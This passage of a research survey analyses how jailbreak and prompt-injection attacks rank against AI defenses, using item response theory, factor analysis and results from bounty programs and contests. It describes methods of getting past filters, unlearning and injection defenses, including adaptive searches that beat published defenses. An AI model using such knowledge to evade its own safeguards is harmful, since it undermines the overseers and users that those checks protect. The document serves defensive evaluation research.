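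| Prompt Guard 2 on requests | 0 | 60 | 0 | 57 | 94 | 42 |
| YuFeng-XGuard on answers | 46 | 81 | 52 | 100 | 91 | 74 |
| Perplexity filter on requests | 100 | 1 | 94 | 100 | 94 | 78 |
| Safety reminder | 100 | 59 | 82 | 96 | 92 | 86 |
| Sample refusals | 100 | 68 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 92 |
| Protective suffix (RPO) | 100 | 89 | 93 | 99 | 96 | 95 |
| Protective suffix (DPP) | 100 | 93 | 92 | 99 | 95 | 96 |

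The table shows "no universally best defense", but WildGuard on requests is a fairly clear leader. It is the best or within three requests of the best against four of the five attacks. It is clearly worse only against the model-written attack, with 60 requests broken compared with 38 for WildGuard on answers.

The most extreme reversal involves the perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, such as apparent gibberish. Computed text A broke all 100 requests under the perplexity filter and none under Prompt Guard 2. Computed text B broke 1 request under the perplexity filter and 60 under Prompt Guard 2. Both attacks use strings computed on other models, so the order of defenses can reverse even between two attacks of the same general kind.

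The 12 defenses fall into six strong ones and six weak ones, with a wide gap between them. The same split appears on GPT-3.5, the other target in this part of the study. Any two defenses have averages less than 25 points apart if they are in the same group, and more than 25 points apart if they are not. The table counts crossings separately for these close and distant pairs, with each pair counted once per target. A pair crosses if one attack breaks at least 10 more requests under the first defense and another attack breaks at least 10 more under the second. The last column raises this minimum to 20. The table also includes pairs among the six models that were tested against 19 attacks.

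| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Crossed by at least 10 | Crossed by at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses, averages less than 25 points apart | 60 | 31 | 20 |
| Defenses, averages more than 25 points apart | 72 | 20 | 4 |
| Models, averages less than 25 points apart | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Models, averages more than 25 points apart | 10 | 2 | 2 |

About half of the close pairs of defenses cross, and about a quarter of the distant pairs do. With the stricter minimum, the shares are 33% and 6%. Computed text B causes all 20 crossings between distant defenses, because a few otherwise weak defenses stop it almost completely. Without that attack, none of the distant pairs would cross by 10 requests in each direction. A large difference in averages is therefore a good guide to which defense is harder for most of these attacks, but a single unusual attack can reverse the order.

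Splitting the variation in each table by source gives a similar result. On Vicuna, differences between defenses account for about 53% of the estimated variance, differences between attacks for 16%, and the remainder for 31%. On GPT-3.5 the shares are 40%, 22% and 39%. With 100 requests per cell, chance in which requests were sampled can explain at most about 5% of either remainder. Nearly all of the rest must come from particular attacks doing better or worse against particular defenses than their averages predict, though not every such interaction changes the order of the defenses.

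The exact counts depend on a small and somewhat dated set of tests. CASCADE used Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because they were easy to attack, which made the differences between defenses easier to see. It chose the five attacks because they succeeded on undefended models, and acknowledges that this may miss attacks aimed at a specific defense. Testing more attacks would give each pair of defenses more chances to change order. Several of the weak defenses let nearly everything through, which leaves little room for their order to change.

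Of the six strong defenses, three filter requests and three filter answers. On both targets, every request filter did better than every answer filter against the disguised task but worse against the model-written attack. Across the two targets, in all 18 pairs of a request filter and an answer filter, each beat the other by at least 10 requests on some attack. The same was true of only 4 of the 12 pairs of the same kind. Like the results from Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that defenses change places most often when they examine different things.

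Combining request filters with answer filters is attractive because each type works better against a different attack. On Vicuna, the disguised task succeeded on 19 requests against two request filters and on 56 against two answer filters, while the model-written attack succeeded on 48 and 11, respectively. With all four filters in place, the disguised task succeeded on 20 requests and the model-written attack on 4. Zhang and colleagues also suggest combining their self-check with their filter, since each stops the attack that the other handles worse. They have not tested that combination against the attack that changes both the encoding and the wording, which beat each defense separately on more than half the requests.

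## How many dimensions lie behind resistance to attack

In CASCADE's tests, every request filter swapped ranks with every answer filter under some attack, while filters of the same kind mostly kept their order. This pattern would appear if attackers had two separate skills, one that helps against request filters and one that helps against answer filters. It probably would not appear if success depended only on the particular pairing of attack and defense. If there are two skills, a single scale is too simple, but a developer could still predict most results without testing every pairing.

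### Attackers with two skills

Multidimensional item response theory gives each attacker several skills instead of one, and gives each defense a separate slope for each skill. With two skills, the formula is

logit P(a, d) = α₁(d) × θ₁(a) + α₂(d) × θ₂(a) − c(d).

Here θ₁(a) and θ₂(a) are the attacker's two skills, α₁(d) and α₂(d) set how much each skill helps against the defense, and c(d) sets how hard the defense is overall. Each further skill adds another product. With one skill, the formula reduces to the 2PL model.

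Suppose θ₁ is skill at getting requests past a filter and θ₂ is skill at getting answers past one. Two request filters, A and B, both have slopes of 1.5 for the request skill and 0.5 for the answer skill, but B is harder (c = 2 instead of 1). An answer filter has slopes of 0.5 for the request skill and 1.5 for the answer skill, with c = 1.

| Attacker | Request skill | Answer skill | Request filter A | Request filter B | Answer filter |
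|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 88% |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 73% | 50% | 73% |

X finds the answer filter hardest and Y finds it easiest, so no single order fits both. An attacker's two skills determine where the answer filter falls in the order. The formula for filter A minus the formula for the answer filter is θ₁ − θ₂, so filter A is easier than the answer filter for attackers whose request skill is higher than their answer skill. Filter B is easier than the answer filter only for attackers whose request skill is higher by more than 1. The two request filters have the same slopes and B is one logit harder, so their order is the same for every attacker. If a new attacker beats filter A 27% of the time, the model predicts 12% against filter B, whatever the attacker's two skills are.

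In the 2PL model, two defenses can swap their order of difficulty only at one level of skill. In a model with two skills, they swap along a line of skill combinations, and one attacker can do better than another against one defense but worse against a second. The invented table showed this reversal between attackers, which no 2PL model with positive slopes could reproduce.

A two-skill model can reproduce that table exactly, but this is not evidence that the model is right, because two skills can fit any table with three attackers, even one of random numbers, if slopes can be negative. The number of dimensions is informative only when it is small relative to the size of the table, or when the model predicts results it was not fitted to.

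### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Factor analysis, an older way of counting dimensions, looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between tests. If one factor were enough, a model that did well on one safety benchmark would tend to do well on all the others.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability on each of their eight benchmarks for 134 language models with complete results, then analyzed the correlations between the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. One factor fitted the correlations badly, with a root-mean-square error of approximation (a measure of misfit) of 0.32, when analysts usually want less than 0.06. It took three factors to pass the usual threshold on another measure, the comparative fit index, and even three did not bring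 the error below 0.06.

The researchers named the largest factor refusal strictness. It includes HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests that rank models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. It also includes a benchmark that tests whether models still refuse when a request changes style. OR-Bench-Hard lies at the opposite end of the same factor. It consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

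This negative correlation is a good reason not to average the two kinds of score, but it doesn't mean that attackers disagree about which model is harder to break. A model that refuses nearly everything would resist most attackers and also frustrate ordinary users. Finding out whether resistance itself has several dimensions requires comparing the tests that use harmful requests with one another.

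Some of these fall under different factors. AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and a health benchmark both belong to a factor that the researchers called contextual harm, which has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness. If scores on both factors are normally distributed, two models picked at random would rank in opposite orders on the two factors about 27% of the time. With a correlation of 0.89, this would happen about 15% of the time.

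The difference may come more from scoring than from harm. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and the health benchmark score answers by matching strings of text, so this factor may partly reflect what this method misses. The remaining factor, truthfulness, combines a test of common misconceptions with a set of requests that models should decline, and it is nearly unrelated to refusal strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor names informal summaries that need more validation.

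When the researchers fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the 5,055 prompts, a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of the held-out models' responses by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Because the data set is so large, even the first of these gains is small per response. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the models' actual responses rises from about 66.0% with one dimension to 67.4% with two and 68.1% with three. The Bayesian information criterion favors two dimensions. The researchers are confident that there are at least two but cannot tell whether there is a third.

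These factors matter more for leaderboards than the unequal slopes that the same study found on all eight benchmarks, because with several factors the ranking of the models can change, not just the ranking of the prompts.

### Direct requests, longer scenarios and copyright

Even within HarmBench, resistance to attack seems to have more than one dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how 81 models responded to 398 HarmBench prompts, using results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. About half the prompts are direct harmful requests, a quarter place the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. A model passed a prompt only if two judges both gave its answer the top safety score.

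The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and compared how well different models predicted them. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual response. Lower is better. The table converts each log-loss back into a typical probability, and the top row shows the result of predicting the overall pass rate of 67% every time.

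| Model | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual response |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every response | 0.634 | 53% |
| One dimension, 2PL | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, 2PL plus a minimum pass rate for each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two dimensions, found from the data | 0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions, one per kind of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
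| Seven dimensions, one per field of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 makes the case against one dimension look stronger than it is. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL model, so it probably predicts much better because 81 language models were too few to estimate the 2PL slopes well. The best one-dimensional model, at 0.322, is a fairer comparison. Three dimensions still beat it in all five random splits of the data. They also beat one dimension when every slope was equal (0.263 compared with 0.330), so the result doesn't depend on the slopes.

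Much of the two-dimensional model's remaining advantage comes from copyright prompts. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing and refusing a dangerous request. When they removed the copyright prompts, adding a second dimension reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 74.6% to 75.7%. The two-dimensional model was again better in all five splits, but a developer who used one score for both direct requests and longer scenarios would lose little accuracy.

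Language models could still rank differently depending on the type of attack. In the three-dimensional model, the ability to resist direct requests has a correlation of 0.785 with the ability to resist longer scenarios. By the same calculation as before, about one pair of language models in five would rank in opposite orders on the two abilities. Most of these pairs are probably close together on both.

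The data don't show how many dimensions there are. Models with two to ten dimensions learned from the data all predicted about equally well, and three named dimensions did about as well as seven. Stewart and colleagues therefore treat the result only as evidence against a single dimension.

### Comparing models of equal ability

Analysts look for differential item functioning by comparing people from two groups who have the same estimated ability. If boys and girls with equal mathematical ability differ in how often they solve a problem about baseball, the problem may also measure knowledge of baseball. A difference in the groups' average scores is not enough to show differential item functioning, because one group may have more ability.

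Stewart and colleagues used this method to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and checked each prompt for differences between developers within the bands. To decide which differences were too large to be due to chance, they simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer had no effect. They set the cutoff for flagging a prompt so that only 5% of these tables would have any flagged prompts.

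When models were matched on a single HarmBench score, 13 of the 398 prompts exceeded the cutoff, compared with only one when models were matched separately on direct requests, longer scenarios and copyright. A second method found 17 prompts above the cutoff with the single score and 2 with separate matching.

A single score can produce such differences by treating unlike models as equals. Suppose two models both pass 80% of the prompts, but one fails mostly on copyright and the other mostly on direct requests. Their total scores match, but they will differ on many individual prompts. A comparison that matched models on copyright scores alone would not treat them as equals.

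The drop from 13 to 1 fits this explanation, but Stewart and colleagues caution that it isn't proof. They estimated the separate abilities from the same prompts they then tested, so those estimates may have absorbed real differences between developers. When they matched models by field of harm instead, two of the 67 cybercrime prompts still stood out.

They also compared closed models with models that anyone can download. The closed models passed 77.6% of prompts and the others 50.7%, but no prompt exceeded the cutoff, so there was no clear sign that any particular prompt was unusually hard for one group, given that group's average ability.

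A developer could run the same test on attackers, for instance to compare people with programs, but with only a few attackers in each group, the test would detect only the largest differences.

### Prompts and tampering

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the benchmark studies to a table of how well each attack works against each defense. The researchers ran 11 attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each version had gone through unlearning, which here meant training meant to remove knowledge about dangerous biology. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model itself by altering its internal activity, deleting some of its parameters or training it a little further. The researchers measured how well each attack brought back correct answers to multiple-choice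 questions.

Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for as much of the variation in a table as possible. In these results, three components explained 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks. This is strong evidence that the attacks don't work entirely separately from one another, because 11 unrelated attacks with equal variation would need about ten components to reach 89%.

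The total of 89% for three components doesn't settle whether one scale is nearly enough. Components are ordered by size, so the largest could account for anything from about 30% to 86%. In Che and colleagues' results, the first component separates two attacks from the rest. Both attacks train the model further on biology papers.

The results of the five prompt attacks correlate much more strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97 across the 65 versions. If the five attacks are weighted equally, correlations this high imply that a single component explains at least 82% of the variation in their results. The tampering attacks correlate less strongly, both with one another and with the prompt attacks.

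The order of defenses can depend on whether attackers can change the model. Two unlearning methods, RMU and representation rerouting, each cut the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, close to guessing. The best prompt attack raised accuracy to 34% for RMU and 28% for rerouting. The best tampering attack, which changes the model itself, raised it to 57% for RMU and 66% for rerouting. RMU is slightly weaker than rerouting against prompts but stronger against tampering. For a company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets nobody retrain it, only the comparison under prompts matters.

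Several features of the study may exaggerate how well a few components explain the results. All the versions come from one original model, and for each of eight unlearning methods, Che and colleagues used eight snapshots from a single training run. The snapshots differ in how far the unlearning had gone, which probably makes the results of many attacks change together. In a smaller experiment with jailbreaks, three components explained 96% of the variation, but with only nine models, eight components would have explained all of it.

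The same calculation can be applied to CASCADE's table of 12 defenses and five attacks for Vicuna. Once each attack's average is subtracted, the first component explains about 78% of the variation, the first two about 90% and the first three about 98%. The total for three is not very informative, because five components would explain all the variation across five attacks. But the 78% is a direct estimate of how much of the variation among those defenses a single scale captures. All five attacks contribute to the first component in the same direction, so it measures a defense's general strength.

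The two smaller components match crossings already visible in the table. One mainly separates computed text B from the other attacks, and its most extreme case is the perplexity filter, which stops that attack almost completely. The other contrasts the disguised task with the model-written attack. Request filters do better against one of these two attacks, and answer filters do better against the other. Each component depends heavily on one or two attacks, so a different selection of attacks could easily make it larger, smaller or absent.

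### Predicting resistance from similar models

If resistance has only a few dimensions, a developer should be able to predict a new model's weaknesses from a small test and the results of similar models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried this with 79 models and 2,622 prompts. They converted each model's responses to numbers that represent their meaning and used these to place the models on a map, with models that answer similarly close together. They then predicted a new model's overall attack success rate from its position.

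A one-dimensional Rasch model was hard to beat. It predicted better than the map alone once the new language model had answered ten prompts. Combining the Rasch model, the map and the new language model's own success rate on the test prompts worked best. With five prompts, the combination's predictions differed from the true success rate by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model.

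The map used eight dimensions, but this number is not an estimate of how many dimensions resistance has. Models' positions on the map depend on everything that makes their answers similar, including features unrelated to safety. Maps based on answers to harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as maps based on a typical category of harmful prompts. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign that the map captures a model's general behavior more than its weaknesses in particular categories. In their main test, they also predict one overall success rate per model, which can be predictable even if the models' order differs from one attack to another.

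Their experiment with defenses bears more directly on the pairing of defense and target. The defense put a sample harmful request and a refusal in front of each prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers chose the best of 220 such samples, then tried it on other models. A sample chosen for the most similar model on the map cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one chosen for another model from the same provider. When a language model judged the responses, instead of a search for refusal phrases, the advantage shrank to 0.9 points (22.1 against 21.2).

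Samples from three well-chosen models achieved at least 93% of the reduction available from all 23. The best sample therefore depends on the target, but the targets seem to fall into a few groups. Helm and colleagues could check this on only 15 targets. The defense also cut the share of harmless prompts that models answered from 73% to 41%.

### Related models and fixed prompts

Similar models also make it harder to count dimensions. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations (2025)* compared 20 open models in pairs and tested how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Two versions of the same model are therefore likely to fail on the same prompts, so testing the second adds little information.

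Most statistical criteria for choosing the number of dimensions assume that the respondents, here the models, are independent. But 36 of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. A quirk they share could show up as a separate dimension, even though it reflects one company's training. Stewart and colleagues warn of the same problem with their groups of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Repeating the analysis with each company's models left out in turn would show whether a dimension depends on one company's models.

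The number of dimensions a study finds depends as much on its choice of prompts and attacks as on its choice of models. HarmBench needs a clearly separate dimension for copyright because a quarter of its prompts ask for copyrighted text, and Che and colleagues found the sharpest division when they tested tampering attacks alongside prompt attacks. A study that uses only direct requests might find one dimension because its tests are all of one kind.

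The benchmark studies also used fixed prompts, so they measure whether a model refuses a given text, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for a text that the model won't refuse. Two models that refuse equally many fixed prompts may differ greatly in how long they resist such a search, and the benchmark results would not reveal a dimension that separates them. The prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' study did include searches, but each had to find one addition that worked for every question, which is harder than adapting to a single request.

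In a small comparison, Timm and colleagues measured how well expert-built and random combinations of attack techniques worked against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in five fields. The ten pairings of model and field ranked in almost the same order for both kinds of attack, with a correlation of 0.93. A single dimension of weakness could explain that agreement, but so could the fact that both kinds of attack drew on the same pool of techniques, and the experts did not tune their attacks to either model. Some individual techniques worked broadly while others depended on the model and the field, so attackers who specialize in different techniques might agree much less.

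## Differences in skill among attackers

Two attackers can differ in level, meaning that one does better than the other against every defense, or in specialty, meaning that each does better than the other against some defense. Adding one term to the Rasch model separates level from specialty:

logit P(a, d) = θ(a) − δ(d) + s(a, d).

Here θ(a) is the attacker's level, δ(d) is the defense's difficulty, and s(a, d) is the specialty, or how much better the attacker does against this defense than level and difficulty predict. Specialties average zero for each attacker and for each defense, because an attacker who did better against every defense would have a higher level, and a defense that every attacker beat more often would have a lower difficulty.

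As in the plain Rasch model, the attacker's level cancels when one compares two defenses, A and B:

logit P(a, A) − logit P(a, B) = δ(B) − δ(A) + s(a, A) − s(a, B).

In this model, attackers can disagree about whether A or B is harder only because of their specialties. Suppose A is one logit harder than B, and specialties are independent and follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, almost every attacker finds A harder. With 0.5, about 8% of attackers find B harder, and with 1, about 24% do.

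### How the mix of attackers changes a ranking

Suppose beginners break defense A on 2% of requests and defense B on 5%, while experts break A on 60% and B on 20%. The experts have a much higher level, by about 2.9 logits on average. They also disagree with the beginners about which defense is harder. If e is the share of experts among the attackers, the average success rates in percent are

A: 2 + 58e

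B: 5 + 15e.

The averages are equal when e is 3/43, or about 7%.

| Share of experts | Average success against A | Average success against B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 31.0% | 12.5% |

Defense A would rank as stronger in a public contest with few experts, but B would rank as stronger in tests by a professional team, even if both rankings were calculated correctly.

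Averaging logits instead of percentages raises the tipping point from 7% to about 35%. Counting attempts instead of people can matter just as much. If 3% of the people are experts and each makes five times as many attempts as a beginner, experts account for about 13% of the attempts. The average success rate per person is then 3.7% for A and 5.5% for B, but per attempt it is 9.8% for A and 7.0% for B.

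These four success rates can't show why the order reverses. The experts may have a specialty that works on A, or skill may matter more against A, which would give it a steeper slope in the 2PL model. Testing a second group of attackers as skilled as the experts would help distinguish these explanations. If that group found A harder than B, skill level could not explain why the two groups disagreed.

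### How unequal people are

In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day capture-the-flag contest where players had to extract protected information from AI systems or make them misbehave. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. A third of those 217 (72 players) solved all 11 and accounted for about 45% of the solves. Nearly everyone solved the easiest challenge, but only 74 solved the last and hardest one. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the last one, compared with only 1 of the other 93.

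That comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the last challenge itself counts towards the ten. A cleaner result from the same figures is that 72 of the 74 players who solved the last challenge had also solved the other ten. On a perfect Guttman scale, all 74 would have done so. Differences in overall skill would produce this pattern. But the contest counted any success within ten days, so a specialist who needed ten minutes for one challenge and three days for another would look the same as someone equally good at both.

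Players also differed greatly in speed. Half of them solved their first challenge within about 19 minutes of opening one, while 11 took more than a day.

The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a much larger contest in March and April 2025, which shows how hard it can be to measure the best attackers. According to Gray Swan (2025), thousands of people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 ways, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded. The top ten players made 8,955 of the successful attempts, or about 14%, if both figures count successes in the same way.

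The top five players tied at 924 breaks each, which suggests that they had reached a maximum. There were 968 combinations of model and kind of misbehavior, so each of these players had probably broken nearly all of them. The contest's leaderboard ranks models by the share of attempts that succeeded, from 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The top five players could eventually break either model, so for them the two probably differed in how many attempts a break took.

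### Bounty hunters and paid testers

Anthropic has offered bounties for breaking its filters, which it calls constitutional classifiers. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to nearly all of a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that Anthropic chose 405 participants from 800 applicants, partly for their experience. The 183 who became active spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the system and submitted 113 reports, for rewards of up to $15,000 each.

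No report answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the most successful participant answered six of the ten across all reports combined. Many of the better reports made the questions sound more harmless or the answers very long, which exploited the grading more than it defeated the filters. The number of answered questions is therefore a weaker measure of the participants' skill against the filters than it appears.

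In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later versions of the system. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
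| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rates fall steadily, but the counts are small. If the last system were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, which may have changed how hard people tried.

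Discovery times varied too. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail, and these took 27 hours to find on average. The only such attack on the second system took 100 hours. The one serious vulnerability in the last system took 30 hours to find, out of about 1,736 hours that participants spent on that system.

A defense can look unbroken only because of who tried to break it. In the bounty program, nobody found an attack that made the third system answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

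For *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI gave its testers less choice, assigning each person ten combinations of a system and a type of task. In each task, a high-priority instruction set a rule, such as not revealing a password, and the tester tried to get the model to break it. The 127 hired testers came from across the United States, and their education ranged from a high school diploma to a doctorate.

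| System | Tasks on which the tester succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| GPT-5 Mini with extra training | 11.7% | 52 |
| The same, plus a second model checking the answers | 7.1% | 43 |

The extra training made the model much harder to break, even though people tried more often. The benefit of the second model is less certain. The drop from 11.7% to 7.1% is about 1.8 standard errors, and people also made fewer attempts, perhaps because they gave up sooner. These figures are averages over all 127 testers, so they do not show how many would have ranked the three systems in this order.

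### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Experience can make an attacker more successful, and so can knowledge of a particular defense. Unlike an attacker with a fixed list of prompts, an adaptive attacker gains that knowledge during the attack and in effect specializes in each defense it faces.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attacks. The researchers developed the attacks with several methods, including reinforcement learning and an automated search that repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. For most of the defenses, the reported attack success rate had been near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and warn against comparing all the defenses, but they tested seven on the same 80 scenarios, in which an AI agent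 read material containing planted instructions. The table gives the percentage of those scenarios in which the attack succeeded on two of the target models.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 1 | 61 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 23 | 95 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 31 | 94 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 25 | 100 |
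| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 35 | 99 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 33 | 82 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 28 | 99 |

On Gemini, the defenses rank in mostly the same order under the fixed and adaptive attacks. Three of the 21 pairs of defenses swap places, and in each case the two defenses are within seven percentage points of each other under both attacks. On Llama, nine of the 21 pairs swap, which is close to what two unrelated rankings would produce. Many of these swaps are also small enough to be chance, but one of the larger ones involves MELON, which is 10 points harder than Model Armor for the fixed attack and 13 points easier for the adaptive one. With 80 scenarios, chance could easily explain the 10-point gap but is less likely to explain the 13-point gap.

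That swap seems to depend on what the attacker knows. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Without information about this method, the search beat MELON 76% of the time on Llama, compared with 82% for Model Armor. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, its success rate rose to 95%, making MELON the easier of the two defenses to beat.

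PIGuard, a filter, was the hardest defense to beat on both models, although MELON tied with it under the fixed attack on Gemini. But Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it.

A fixed attack may also be too weak to rank defenses. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defense, so all seven defenses tied at zero. The adaptive search's success rates ranged from 47% against spotlighting, which marks outside material so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, to 81% against Protect AI. Spotlighting was the hardest defense to beat on GPT-5 Mini but the easiest on Gemini.

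Fixed attacks can underrate a defense as well as overrate it. In Guo and colleagues' tests with fixed prompts, a second model that checked the answers added little protection to the model with extra training. But when they trained an attacking model against the same system, the second model greatly slowed the attacker's progress.

### Why people and programs are hard to compare

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest shared 29 scenarios with the automated search. In each of these, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

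This comparison is between a group of people and a single run of an automated search. Hundreds of people might try the same scenario, and the group succeeded if any one of them did. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. Nasr and colleagues note that several independent runs would probably have improved the search's results too.

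Open contests attract beginners and people who submit the same prompt repeatedly, so an average over all participants makes human attackers look weak. Comparing people with programs by number of attempts is also unfair, because a program can make hundreds of attempts while a person writes a few. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, unlike a program with a fixed budget.

Automated attackers have since improved relative to people. On scenarios that Wallace and colleagues took from a later public competition, OpenAI's GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human participants had. Even the ordinary GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without testing it first, did about as well as the people. These results compare overall success, so they don't show whether the same targets are hard for people and programs.

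### Who takes part, and when they stop

People choose which contests to enter and which challenges to try, so a success rate depends on those choices as well as on the defense. In Bozdemir and colleagues' contest, 47 of the 217 active players never opened the last challenge, and all 47 had solved fewer than ten challenges. The success rate on the last challenge is 34% among all active players and 44% among those who tried it.

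Such choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 20% of the players in the earlier example are experts. If everyone tries both defenses, the average success rate is 13.6% against A and 8% against B. If the beginners skip B because they have heard that it is hard, only the experts' results count, and the success rate against B rises to 20%. B then looks weaker than A, although no player has become better at breaking it.

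Learning during a contest has a similar effect, because people need more attempts against whichever defense they try first, while they are still practicing. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a contest in which teams wrote emails that tried to make an AI email assistant send a message without the user's permission. Against a text-classifying filter, successful teams averaged 157 attempts before their first success in the first email scenario and 46 to 55 in each of the other three. The scenario itself may explain part of the difference, but the researchers warn that teams often practiced on one version and then reused a working attack on others.

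They therefore preferred to count the share of teams that eventually succeeded among those that tried. Their ranking of the defenses stayed similar when they looked only at teams that had solved several versions, and when they reran the filters on all the collected attacks, so it is less likely that the ranking only reflected who took part.

In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 24% succeeded with it, on the same task. A filter that only blocks text should not make an attack easier, so the difference is hard to explain without learning or changes in effort. Players may have reused what worked without the filter, or more of the skilled players may have tried the version with it. The scoring also rewarded shorter prompts, so players who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variations, each of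 which could count as another success.

Sharing solutions makes people look more alike and more skilled than they are. If one expert passes an attack to twenty beginners, the table gains twenty successes but no new information about the defense. Guo and colleagues tried to discourage this by splitting a bounty among everyone who succeeded against a combination, so anyone who gave away a solution would get a smaller share. The bounty was $30 for each person assigned to the combination, usually $510 in total. LLMail-Inject similarly reduced the points for a challenge by 15% each time another team solved it.

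### Data for separating level from specialty

Measuring attackers' overall skill levels and specialties separately requires results for many attackers, each of whom has faced several defenses. No published analysis appears to have done this for human attackers. The ratings in RedTeam Arena gave each player a single skill level and did not measure specialties.

Several contests have released data that could help. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes 137,063 chats in which teams tried to get past 44 defenses that other teams had built. Every defense failed at least once. But only 35 of the 163 registered teams broke any, so most teams' results can't help rank the defenses. The online games Gandalf and Tensor Trust have also produced large collections of attacks, mostly attempts to get past instructions that protect a password or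 an account.

LLMail-Inject is the best suited of these. It has 461,640 submissions from 839 participants, and it records the team number, the time and the outcome of each stage of the attack. The first phase combined five defenses with four email scenarios and two target models, for a total of 40 versions of the challenge, so a team could face each defense in up to eight versions. A single surprising success could be luck, but unusually good results against one defense in most of its eight versions would suggest that the team was especially skilled at attacking it.

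The published results suggest that attackers' skill level and specialty both matter. Among teams that eventually got past a filter, the number of failed attempts before the first success varied widely. It averaged 89 for the text classifier, with a standard deviation of 426, and 506 for a language model used to detect planted instructions, with a standard deviation of 948. Differences in skill level could explain much of that spread, as could luck and the order in which teams tried the challenges.

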